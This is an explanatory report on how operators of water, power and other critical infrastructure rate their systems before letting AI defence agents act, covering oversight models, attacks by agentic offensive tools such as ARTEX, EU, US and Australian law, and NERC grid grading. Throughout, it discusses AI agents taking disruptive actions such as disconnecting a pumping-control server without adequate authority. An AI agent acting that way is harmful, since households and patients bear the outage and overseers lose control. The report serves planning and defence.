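# Classifying Critical Infrastructure Before Deploying AI Defence Agents

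## AI defence agents in critical infrastructure and why systems are rated first

An AI defence agent is software that interprets security data, chooses among possible defensive actions and can carry them out. Defensive actions are steps against a suspected attack, from advising an analyst to disconnecting a machine. Critical infrastructure consists of the systems and services, such as electricity, water and health care, whose loss would seriously harm a society. Its operators are interested in these agents because attackers now use AI to move faster than security staff can respond. But a defensive action can itself interrupt the service, so operators rate their systems, and the actions an agent might take on them, before they decide what the agent may do alone.

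Suppose a water company's agent monitors the network around a pumping-control server, the computer that tells a group of pumps when to run. The server opens a connection to an address it has never contacted before. The agent's analysis points to an intruder, and the agent can disconnect the server. If the intruder is real, disconnection may stop them before they reach the pumps. But the traffic might come from a contractor who has installed a new remote-maintenance tool, in which case the agent would cut the control room off from its pumps unnecessarily. How much that would matter depends on facts that no security alert contains and that someone has to collect beforehand, such as whether the pumps keep running without the server and, if they don't, how many hours of water the reservoirs hold.

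### Control systems and their priorities

The pumping-control server is part of the company's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and customer records. The two often share network connections, so an intruder who gets into IT can sometimes reach OT.

Most control systems run as a loop. Sensors measure something physical, such as the level in a tank. A programmable controller, a small rugged computer near the equipment, reads the sensors many times a second, compares the readings with a target, and starts a pump or opens a valve when the two differ. Supervisory servers like the one in the example gather readings from many controllers and send them new targets. Operator workstations display all of this to control room staff and pass on their commands. The safety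 system is separate equipment outside the loop that brings the process to a safe state when a reading passes a set limit, for instance by stopping a pump when the pressure gets too high.

Disconnecting one of these parts can have almost no effect or a large one. Many controllers keep following their last instructions when they lose contact with the server that supervises them, so a water company may manage for hours without it. If the server coordinates pumps at several sites, the effects can appear within minutes. Disconnecting an operator workstation does not directly stop anything, but staff cannot see what the process is doing if they have no other screen. Interfering with a safety system is the most dangerous of these steps, because it can either halt the whole process or leave it running unprotected.

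Office security traditionally puts confidentiality first because the usual harm is stolen data. Operational technology (OT) puts safety and availability ahead of it. A stranger learning the level of a water tank does little harm, but a loss of pressure can draw contaminated water into the pipes. In ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell notes that older operational systems may be hard to patch or unable to support modern security controls. A restart that interrupts an office worker for five minutes may need a planned shutdown in a plant. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, a security vendor, says in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that the wrong defensive action in OT and medical settings can disrupt as much as the attack.

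### Playbooks, agents and the people over them

Security teams have automated some responses for years. Playbook automation carries out fixed responses and does not choose among them. If known malware appears on a laptop, for example, the software always isolates the laptop and notifies an analyst. The people who wrote the playbook can read it through and test each branch before it goes live.

An agent built on a large language model can search the logs for related activity, compare explanations and choose any response its permissions allow. For the pumping-control server, a playbook with a single rule about disconnection can only disconnect the server or leave it alone. An agent might block the suspicious connection and keep the link to the pumps open, or only wake the duty engineer. This flexibility can make the response less disruptive, but it also means that nobody can list in advance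 everything the agent will do or rely on it to treat two similar alerts alike. A bad disconnection does the same damage whichever software carries it out, but the playbook's author made the choice months earlier, with time to ask the plant's engineers, while the agent makes it in seconds.

*Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published by Fastly, which sells web protection, relays a warning from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that logging systems and playbook tools can slow down or fail when many attacking AI agents strike at once. This only partly supports using defence agents, since an agent that depends on the same logs would lose the information it needs when they fail.

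People can oversee an agent in two ways. With a human in the loop, the agent cannot act until a person approves. For example, it may prepare a disconnection and wait for the duty engineer. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person supervises and can interrupt. Approval is only as fast as the person who gives it, and an engineer who receives forty requests a night may begin to approve them unread. Supervision protects the plant only if somebody notices a mistake and can reverse it before it causes harm. An address can be unblocked in a moment, but restarting a pumping station may require a crew on site.

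Vendors' language tends to blur which actions need human approval. In MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, recommends a "human in the lead", with people keeping oversight of critical decisions. The phrase doesn't define which decisions are critical, so it is unclear whether a person must approve disconnecting a pumping-control server or may merely watch it happen. Before the current products appeared, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) had listed thresholds for authorising autonomous defence agents among the things the field needed to determine.

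### Acting wrongly and acting too late

An agent acts wrongly when it interrupts a service because of a false positive, an alert that reports an attack where there is none, or when its response to a real attack does more harm than the intruder would have done. It acts too late when the intruder reaches the pumps while the agent is still gathering evidence or waiting for approval. Making an agent more cautious reduces wrong actions but increases late ones, so an operator has to weigh the two for each system and action.

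Even a considered precaution can stop a service. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast, shut down its pipeline after ransomware hit its office network, and filling stations in several states ran out of fuel. People made that decision, but an AI agent with the same authority could make it in seconds and with less information.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that this burden gives attackers an advantage. Defenders cannot copy the way attackers use agents without risking damage to the systems they protect, so attacks may grow while automated defence struggles to keep up. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he proposes estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the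 least risky ones first. Often these actions only advise a person and do not touch any system.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security vendor, disputes part of this in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*. He argues that attackers have constraints too, because an agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence can get its operator arrested. A defender whose AI-driven firewall change breaks a VPN, the encrypted link that remote staff use, faces an outage review or perhaps a lawsuit. Krell sees this as a governance problem that organisations can ease by approving low-risk, reversible actions in advance, and he and Chismon largely agree on that. But his VPN example comes from an office. In a waterworks or a hospital, much of the harm from a bad change falls on households and patients, who aren't involved in the outage review.

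Faster software does not remove every cause of a late response. Florian Roth, head of research at the vendor Nextron Systems, observes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. Some of that hour is presumably spent finding out what depends on the system and who has the authority to stop it. A criticality rating grades a system by the harm that would follow if it failed or were misused. Assigning one lets the operator do much of this work before an alert arrives. According to MeriTalk, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urges organisations to designate in advance the staff with authority to contain an attack.

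### How fast attacks move

That advice was part of an alert that CISA issued on 30 November 2026 about agentic offensive frameworks, which are tools that use large language models to automate stages of an intrusion. The best known, ARTEX, began as a tool for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. CISA reported "numerous incidents" across federal, state and local government and critical infrastructure organisations, but did not say how many.

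Two weeks earlier, the FBI had reported that some intrusions using ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Energy and health care were among the sectors under attack.

The most striking numbers come from security vendors. Elastic's research, which Harmon cited to MeriTalk while arguing for automated defence, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. CrowdStrike said that a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda breached about 140 targets in 11 days with ARTEX agents. That is about 13 a day, which measures how widely the group could spread its effort rather than how quickly it took over any one network. Both companies see a great many intrusions and may well be right, but they also sell products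 to defend against them.

These figures don't measure how long an intruder needs to get from an office computer to a pump controller. Eight minutes is too short for people to deliberate, which is a good reason to let an agent suspend a stolen office account without asking. It is a much weaker reason to let the agent disconnect the pumping-control server, because the intruder may have more barriers to cross to reach it and a mistake would do more harm.

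So far AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and more numerous. CISA said that the frameworks change neither the techniques attackers use nor the vulnerabilities they target. None of the AI use that the NCSC observed in real attacks in the year to August 2026 enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). It is harder to judge how much the volume of attacks has changed. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of software patches. CISA issued its alert ten weeks later, so Martin's observation is a poor guide to the present.

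Many of the defences are familiar, as are the techniques. Roth recommends that operators reduce what an attacker can reach and keep only the open ports and vendor connections they can justify. The NCSC gave similar advice on 24 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, it said that agentic defence will eventually be the best answer to tools like ARTEX, but that the programmes need to mature and basic security should come first.

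### Products, pilots and plans in late 2026

The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) reports that Google launched a platform in 2026 to find and resolve threats from AI-driven attacks, while Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak focus on finding vulnerabilities. The existence of these products and programmes is not evidence that any operator lets an agent change settings in a live plant. CISA and its partners advise organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems.

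WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported in October that two pilot projects on British government systems had helped to identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities and to detect potential threats. Project DROMOS, in which the NCSC uses frontier AI to search government code for flaws, found hundreds of potential issues in its pilot. These results are useful evidence about finding weaknesses, but they give an operator little evidence about whether an agent can safely contain an intruder while the pumps are running.

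The most ambitious plan is Britain's Cyber Shield. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes it as a programme "to build agentic detection, analysis and response". In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said the capability would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. In the fuller outline the NCSC published in July, "red" agents would probe networks for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time, under the control of the organisations that own the networks.

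Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the six functions listed in the outline. The agents would have to be reliable and explainable enough for users to trust them with significant changes in real time. They would need a secure way to cooperate, under either national authority or a single organisation's, and a way to share what they learn across organisations. The remaining functions are finding and mitigating vulnerabilities automatically, scanning critical internet addresses, and taking rapid national measures such as blocking malicious domains. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* notes that national scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not.

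In July, Krell's verdict was "No timeline, no budget", as quoted in Lagonsin's *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (2026). In October the government committed £60 million, including a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury also promised to scope a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out agentic security tools in critical infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) records that the Budget assigned the £60 million to a first phase, so the total cost remains unknown. The NCSC now presents Cyber Shield as a five-year programme in which it supplies the core platform and data and industry builds the defensive tools, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

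Despite the five-year span, the Treasury had not said when the tools would be deployed or how far they would act without human oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. For an operator deciding what to let an agent do, the limit on autonomy matters more than the date.

Krell's other objection, he told Lagonsin, is that many operators lack a clear view of their own OT networks, and an agent cannot fix a vulnerability on a system its owner does not know exists. He cited a government-commissioned study which found that routers and switches between IT and OT routinely go unpatched because neither team claims ownership. An agent might well have to use one of those devices to isolate the pumping-control server from the office network.

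## How law and regulation decide what is critical

Laws classify critical infrastructure in two ways. Some designate whole organisations, such as a water company, and give them a set of duties. Others grade individual systems, so one control computer may need stronger protection than another in the same building. System grades are the more useful starting point for deciding what a defence agent may do, because the agent acts on machines. Many operators don't have these grades because the law in their country or sector designates only the organisation.

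### Europe's two directives

The European Union adopted its two main laws on the subject in December 2022. NIS2, formally *Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, covers cybersecurity. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), formally *Directive (EU) 2022/2557*, covers other hazards such as floods, sabotage and terrorism. Both remain in force, though in January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to simplify compliance with NIS2.

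NIS2 covers medium-sized and larger organisations of the types listed in its annexes, according to *Chapter I*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the directive's opening articles. The annexes span 18 sectors, including energy, drinking water, food and postal services. EU law treats a company as medium-sized or larger once it has 50 staff, or once its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million.

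Large organisations in the first annex's sectors, which include energy, health and water, are essential entities. A few digital services, such as top-level domain registries, are essential at any size, as Hannes Snellman also shows. Most of the rest are "important" entities. Both kinds must manage their cyber risks and send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. They differ mainly in how they are supervised. Authorities can inspect an essential entity at any time, but they normally investigate an important one only after some sign of a breach of the rules.

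*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* uses a size rule because the previous directive, from 2016, left each government to identify its own essential operators. According to the recitals, governments did this very differently, and a uniform criterion was meant to remove those differences and give companies legal certainty. A firm can now tell from its headcount and accounts whether the directive applies to it.

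CER still works case by case. Each government assesses the risks to essential services, then names the organisations whose disruption would have significant effects. It considers how many people use the service, which other sectors rely on it, how large an area an outage would affect and whether anyone else could supply it. Governments had to name the first round of organisations by 17 July 2026. The cybersecurity duties in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* apply to every organisation named this way, so they can cover a small waterworks that falls below the size rule.

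### American sectors and Australian assets

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Presidents have applied that definition through sixteen sectors, including energy, water, health care and commercial facilities. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center from 2018 to 2022, notes in *Examining Critical Infrastructure Definitions and Priorities* that the government's power to impose requirements is limited and mostly doesn't depend on whether it has called a company critical. Companies in a sector mainly receive information and offers of help, while binding rules come from individual regulators, such as those for the grid and for pipelines.

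CISA also keeps two narrower lists. The National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, which dates from 2006, lists assets whose disruption would have national consequences. The Section 9 list, named after a section of a 2013 executive order, covers infrastructure where one cyber incident could reasonably cause a regional or national catastrophe. It is secret and has entries in the low hundreds, most of them corporations. A power company on the list learns that it is very important, but the listing doesn't identify which of its control systems are.

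Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 names assets and sets thresholds for many of them based on the service they provide. A water utility's network is critical if it serves at least 100,000 connections, and a hospital is critical if it has a general intensive care unit. These tests are about as easy to apply as a headcount and reflect the likely harm more closely. Those responsible for an asset must give the government details of its ownership and operation and report cyber incidents, within 12 hours in the most serious cases. For many types of asset, they must also maintain a written risk management programme. The minister can declare an asset a "system of national significance", which can add duties such as response plans and exercises. An amendment in late 2024 extended the Act to associated systems that store business-critical data.

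A critical water asset is still an entire network of pipes, plant and computers, so the designation does not separate a pumping-control server from a billing system. One provision of the Act does address the harm that defensive action can cause. If a serious incident is under way and the owner cannot or will not deal with it, the government can order the owner to take a particular step or have its own cyber agency intervene. Before authorising either, the minister must consider how it would affect the functioning of the asset. An operator faces the same consideration with a defence agent, but the minister makes the judgment during the incident, and the designation includes no such judgment made in advance.

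### The complaint about long lists

Kolasky argues that the United States has broadened the term "critical infrastructure" so much that it no longer helps anyone set priorities. The sectors it covers contain more than 300,000 water and wastewater facilities and about 100,000 schools, and a full count of assets would run into the millions. An early federal attempt at a national asset database produced more than 77,000 entries, including petting zoos and popcorn factories.

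The prioritisation programme was meant to fix this, but in 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that CISA and other users found its results of little use. Kolasky, whose centre managed the list, agrees. His staff tried using it to guide hurricane recovery and to decide which organisations had to keep running during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it was never adequate, partly because states had supplied the data inconsistently. Danielle Jablanski's *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Prioritization* (Atlantic Council, 2023) reports that only 14 of 56 states and territories had sent updates since 2017. It adds that no standard measure exists for comparing, say, a town waterworks in Wyoming with a large energy supplier in Florida, and proposes a common score based on attack scenarios, including whether an incident would exhaust local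 emergency services.

European lists are growing too. Sommerer, Schauer and colleagues (2025) report in *How Critical is Critical?* that Austria expects the number of organisations it classes as critical or essential to rise from roughly 400 to about 4,000 under NIS2. They object that such lists are static, while an organisation's importance changes with the emergency. A size rule can also miss a small but very important firm, such as one that sterilises all of a large hospital's surgical instruments.

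They propose scoring each organisation from 0 to 100 for a particular disaster, based on how badly the event affects it, how well it can cope, its legal status or place in supply chains, and its role in society. In one of their examples, a small grocery without a generator needs help in a power cut before a hospital that has one, because the hospital can carry on. That may be a sensible way to allocate generators, but it would be a poor guide for a defence agent, which should be more careful with the hospital's systems than with the grocery's, whether or not the hospital can keep running through a blackout.

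CISA seems to accept much of the criticism. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, acting director Nick Andersen said the agency was starting to shift its focus from broad sectors to the "crown jewels", the specific systems whose disruption would do the most damage. He wants an attack surface small enough to manage and invest in. His examples, such as grid connections and health care databases, are much closer than sectors to what an agent would act on. They are not criteria, though, and the legal definition stays the same unless Congress amends it.

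NIS2 was mainly meant to establish which organisations owe a minimum standard of care. A long list drawn up by a simple rule works well enough for that, because it leaves companies little room to argue that they aren't important enough to be covered. But the critics are right that a list of 4,000 organisations can't show a government which ones to help first.

### Grading systems on the North American grid

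The electricity grid of the United States and much of Canada has a much more detailed scheme, which grades systems. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. NERC's CIP-002 standard classifies computer systems.

The version in force is CIP-002-5.1a, which FERC approved in 2016. FERC approved a successor, CIP-002-8, in March 2026. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance, says in its *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) that the new version becomes enforceable on 1 July 2028, though companies may adopt the accompanying revised standards early. The steps below follow version 5.1a, and version 8 keeps all the numbers for power stations and substations.

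A company begins with its sites: control centres, substations, power stations and a few special facilities, such as those needed to restart the grid after a blackout. At each site it looks for devices whose loss, degradation or misuse would harm equipment that the grid needs to operate reliably. The harm must occur within 15 minutes of the device failing to work or working wrongly. A relay that trips a faulty line meets this test, but a computer that stores last month's readings does not. Having a backup does not exempt a device, because an attacker who can compromise one machine can often compromise the other.

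The company then groups these devices into systems and puts each system in one of three classes.

The high-impact category covers the systems of major control centres. These include every centre that a reliability coordinator uses to oversee the grid across a wide region. They also include centres that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts (MW) of generation, and centres that control certain important substations or power stations.

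Medium impact covers those substations and power stations themselves, along with smaller control centres. At a power station of 1,500 MW or more, this class includes only shared systems that could disrupt at least 1,500 MW of output within 15 minutes. In a station with four 500 MW units, a controller that runs one unit puts 500 MW at risk, so this criterion does not make it medium impact. If the controls of a shared cooling system could stop three units within 15 minutes, they put 1,500 MW at risk and are medium impact. Owners therefore have a good reason to keep the controls of the four units separate.

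Everything else that falls within the standard is low impact.

### One substation, step by step

Transmission equipment at 500 kilovolts (kV) or more is automatically medium impact. The class of equipment between 200 and 499 kV depends on a points calculation, which NERC's *CIP-002-8* leaves unchanged. Each line connecting a substation to another earns points based on its voltage. To be medium impact, the substation must total more than 3,000 points and connect, at 200 kV or higher, to at least three other substations.

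Consider an invented substation with seven lines.

| Lines | Points per line | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 345 kV | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| Two at 230 kV | 700 | 1,400 |
| Three at 115 kV | none | 0 |
| Total | | 4,000 |

The total exceeds 3,000. If the 345 kV lines run to two different substations and both 230 kV lines run to a third, the substation has the required three neighbours, and the systems that protect and control its 230 and 345 kV equipment are medium impact. A transmission operator's control centre that runs this substation therefore becomes high impact.

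If both 345 kV lines ran to the same neighbour, the substation would still have 4,000 points, but this criterion would no longer apply because the substation would have only two neighbours at the required voltage. A single line can also change the result. A substation with four 230 kV lines to four neighbours has 2,800 points and stays low impact, while a fifth line would bring it to 3,500 and make it medium impact, even if the control equipment is identical.

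A site can also be rated medium impact without meeting a numerical threshold, if grid planners have identified it as critical to keeping the wider network stable or if a nuclear plant depends on it.

Version 8 changes how control centres are classified. At present every centre that performs a transmission operator's functions is at least medium impact, however small its network. From 2028 a centre that is not high impact will get points for each line it monitors and controls, on a scale that also counts lower voltages. It will be medium impact only if its total is above 6,000. A centre with twelve 115 kV lines at 250 points each and two 230 kV lines at 700 each scores 4,400, so its systems could drop from medium to low even though an attacker could do the same harm through them as before. Companies whose lines mainly serve local customers may leave some of those lines out of the count if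 the full total is below 12,000.

### The case for fixed lines

Before NERC adopted numeric criteria, the first version of CIP-002 left each company to devise its own method for deciding which of its assets were critical. NERC surveyed the results for the second half of 2008. Only 31 percent of the independent companies that responded reported at least one critical asset, and only 23 percent reported a critical cyber asset. Michael Assante, then NERC's chief security officer, acknowledged that small companies might explain some of this, according to eWeek's *Before Grid Hack Reports, NERC Advises Industry on Cyber Assets*. But fewer than 63 percent of transmission owners had named a critical asset, which is harder to explain by company size. Naming one brought costs and obligations, so companies had an incentive to find none. NERC (2011) was also concerned that the results varied greatly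 by region.

In *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), FERC approved 17 "bright line" criteria for identifying what is critical. These replaced the companies' own methods, which FERC found generally inadequate as companies applied them. It expected the number of control centres identified as critical to rise from 425 to 553, or 74 percent of all control centres.

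Two utilities objected to the criteria. Hydro-Québec said they selected assets by voltage and megawatts without assessing whether the grid depended on them, and suggested allowing both approaches. NV Energy saw no technical justification for the thresholds and thought protecting some of the extra facilities would add little. FERC rejected both arguments, though it called version 4 an interim step. Version 5 kept the numerical thresholds but replaced the division between critical and non-critical assets with today's three classes.

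The substation with the fifth line shows that Hydro-Québec had a point, and the new rule for control centres provides more evidence. NERC based the 6,000-point threshold on a field test, which FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) summarises. None of the 22 companies near the threshold, including those above it, showed an effect on the grid serious enough to merit a medium rating under a range of power-flow scenarios. The threshold is therefore cautious. Still, the 2008 survey is a strong argument against going back, and engineers can test a fixed threshold and change it for everyone at once.

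### What a class brings and what it leaves open

High and medium impact systems come under the full set of CIP standards, which require staff training, controlled network and physical boundaries, security patching, recovery plans, checks on suppliers and authorisation for changes. Low impact systems have a shorter but growing list of requirements. CIP-003-9 adds controls on vendors' remote access. It took effect on 1 April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP April 2026 Update Letter* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low Impact Systems* (2023) explains that similar rules previously applied only to more critical systems.

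Equipment assigned to a class may still lack some of the controls required for that class. Some older equipment cannot do what the standards require, and the revised versions let its owner choose an equally effective alternative without prior approval. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) accepts this but orders NERC to develop criteria and mandatory reporting, because FERC feared that companies would exempt themselves without anyone else knowing.

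The scheme also has large gaps for anyone planning to use an agent. It largely leaves out the local distribution wires that supply homes and most hospitals. A company must identify its low impact sites but need not list the systems in them, so an agent could come across devices that no one has recorded. NERC grades violations by how many systems a company missed or rated too low, with no equivalent for rating them too high. A cautious company may therefore choose the higher rating when unsure, which improves protection but makes the class a less exact measure of harm.

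A more basic limit is that the class does not show which defensive actions a system can tolerate. The standard is meant to match protection to the harm that "loss, compromise, or misuse" of a system could cause, but an agent's owner needs to know the harm from each separately. An intruder who controls a protective relay can take a healthy line out of service. If an agent cuts the relay's network connection, the relay will usually keep protecting the line on its own. Cutting the substation's only link to the control centre is more serious, because staff there can no longer see or operate the equipment. Both the relay and the device that handles the link may be classed as medium impact.

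The 15-minute test comes closest to filling this gap, since a device passes if its absence alone would soon cause harm. But a device also passes if only its misuse would cause harm, and the class does not record which was the case. Under the rule about backups, two servers that do the same job are each rated as if they stood alone, even though isolating one may be harmless. Operators have to add the missing information through their own ratings, and can use methods such as the US government's FIPS 199 or the international IEC 62443 standards.

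### Pipelines and nuclear plants

After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security in the United States, issued Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02 and has since revised it several times. The directive requires owners of pipelines that the TSA considers critical to identify their "critical cyber systems", meaning any IT or OT system whose compromise could disrupt operations. It has no numerical thresholds or classes.

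It also has no 15-minute limit, so it can include office systems, like those attacked at Colonial, that the grid standard would normally leave out. The disadvantage is that owners again decide what is critical, as power companies did in 2008. TSA tries to limit this by reviewing owners' plans, and it can require them to add systems they left out.

The pipeline directive requires a defensive response to be available. Owners must be able to isolate their industrial control systems when an IT incident endangers the safety or reliability of OT. But they still have to decide when isolation is worth the disruption and whether an agent may order it.

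The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a graded approach to nuclear security. A plant identifies the functions that matter to safety and security, assigns each a level based on the consequences of compromise, and protects the systems that perform each function according to its level. The agency's guidance gives an example with five levels, from reactor protection at level 1, the strictest, to office systems at level 5. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own rule for systems that serve safety, security and emergency functions, and CIP-002 exempts systems covered by that rule.

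Here the grade restricts what an agent can do. In the agency's example, data may flow out of a level 1 system, but none may come in over the network from a less protected one. An agent on the office network could receive readings from the reactor protection system but could not change that system's settings or shut it down. Under the NRC's guidance, plants should also not apply a security control that would impair a safety, security or emergency function, and should find another way to provide the protection. Engineers can check for such impairment before they install a control, but for an agent that chooses its response during an attack, they would have to check in advance every action it could take.

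## How an operator rates its own systems

Legal designations, and even the classes in CIP-002, don't show how much harm losing a particular system would do, so an operator that plans to use a defence agent has to rate for itself how critical each of its systems is. The process starts with a list of equipment and ends with a grade for each system and a named person responsible for it.

A hypothetical water utility supplies 120,000 people from one treatment works, which disinfects the water with chlorine gas. Five pumping stations lift the water into hilltop reservoirs, which hold about ten hours of ordinary demand and supply customers by gravity. The utility wants to rate its office laptops, its billing system and three systems more closely connected to its water operations. The first is a data server between the office and control networks that passes plant readings to office staff. The second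 is the pumping-control server, which controls when the five stations run. The third is the chlorine safety shutdown, which closes the gas supply when detectors find a leak.

### Listing the equipment and its purpose

CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), written with eight US and foreign partners, explains how to build the list of devices. The operator first decides which sites to cover, who collects the data and who checks it. Staff then survey the network and walk round the plant, because a network scan can miss a device that is switched off or rarely connected. CISA prioritises fourteen details about each device, including its address, model, location, user accounts and criticality.

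At the utility, the walk turns up two laptops in a maintenance van. The old asset list records them as office laptops, but engineers plug them into pump controllers to change the programs, so they belong with the control equipment. Attackers use this route. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 24 percent of respondents named removable media, including engineering laptops, as an entry point, up from 15 percent.

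Some connections are easy to miss because no single team installed them. In the same survey, 26 percent of the AI deployments in operational use could write data or commands to control systems, and respondents did not know whether another 26 percent could. These deployments typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and none of the companies involved documents whether the combined system can send commands to the plant.

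The utility lists each device with the service it supports. Jablanski's paper for the Atlantic Council describes a debate over whether to rank assets (particular machines) or functions (such as supplying water). Ranking machines tends to produce long lists of software flaws with little indication of what each could do to the plant, while ranking functions tends to produce alarming outcomes with no realistic account of how an attack would cause them. A defence agent's owner needs to know which functions depend on which machines, because the agent acts on a machine and the harm is to a function. The utility therefore records that the controller at its eastern pumping station fills the reservoir for 30,000 people and the district hospital.

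### Starting from unacceptable outcomes

The operator then writes down the outcomes it will not accept. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, recommends doing this before deciding whether to use AI for a function at all (*Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, 2023). The utility lists undisinfected water reaching customers, a chlorine leak that could injure staff or neighbours, a loss of pressure in any district, and any interruption to the hospital's supply.

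A conventional risk assessment multiplies the harm from each event by its probability. Suppose the utility expects a serious chlorine release once in 10,000 years, at a cost of £50 million, and an infected laptop twice a year, at £2,500 each time. Both have an expected cost of £5,000 a year, but a sensible manager would not let an agent treat the two systems alike. The probability estimate is also less reliable than the harm estimate, because it depends on what attackers choose to do.

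Waterfall Security's *Cybersecurity in Power Generation* (2024) similarly criticises the risk assessment examples in IEC 62443, the international standards for securing control systems. It argues that they leave out improbable events that a power station could not tolerate, and proposes starting from consequences. Waterfall sells security hardware to power stations, so it stands to gain if they worry about extreme attacks. But the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also advises engineers to plan for what can happen rather than what is likely to happen.

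The utility considers probability when it decides how much to spend on protection, but not in the criticality rating, which measures only the harm.

### Tracing dependencies

For each unacceptable outcome, the utility works backwards through whatever would have to fail to cause it. Pressure drops if a reservoir empties, and a reservoir empties if its pumps stop. The station controllers can run for a while without the pumping-control server, but they get reservoir levels only from that server. After half an hour without it, they stop the pumps to avoid an overflow. The utility then has about ten hours before pressure drops.

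The server also depends on the air-conditioning unit in its small room, which the buildings team looks after. If that unit stops on a warm day, the server will overheat. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) uses a failed chiller as its example of equipment that security programmes overlook. CISA's sample ratings for the water sector put heating and air conditioning in the lowest of three classes. That is reasonable for an office, but the unit in the server room needs the same rating as the server.

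Some dependencies have mechanical or manual fallbacks, such as pressure relief valves, analogue gauges and hand-operated switches. NIST recommends counting these in the assessment and allowing for the time staff need to reach a remote site. The utility's crews can run pumps from panels at the stations, but they can staff only three of the five stations at once.

Operators often don't know how long such a fallback would last. In another SANS survey in 2026, only 15 percent of the 696 practitioners said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 percent did not know, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Every security chief who answered expected the plant to keep running if the entire IT network were compromised. The chiefs were a smaller group answering a different question, so the contrast is only suggestive.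 The 40 percent is more troubling, because an operator that doesn't know how long it can run by hand can't say how long it could do without its equivalent of the pumping-control server. It can find out only by timing a manual run of the plant with the crews who would have to do it.

People and suppliers also belong in the chain. In the same survey, 68 percent of respondents said losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

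### Zones and security levels

Once the operator knows what depends on what, it can group its systems. IEC 62443 calls a group of systems with the same security requirements a zone, and a controlled connection between zones a conduit. A conduit might let a control system send readings to a monitoring system but block traffic the other way. Under IEC 62443-3-2, the part of the standard that covers this step, the operator separates business systems from control systems, and safety systems from the rest.

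The utility ends up with four zones. Laptops and billing go in the office zone. The data server has a buffer zone to itself. The pumping-control server shares the control zone with the operator workstations and the two laptops from the van. The chlorine shutdown has its own zone, and its only conduit carries readings out to the control room.

IEC 62443 also assigns security levels to zones, which describe the threat a zone is protected against, not how critical it is. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple methods and few resources. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems. Level 4 protects against attackers with the same knowledge, extensive resources and strong motivation. Waterfall interprets only level 4 as addressing attacks by nation states.

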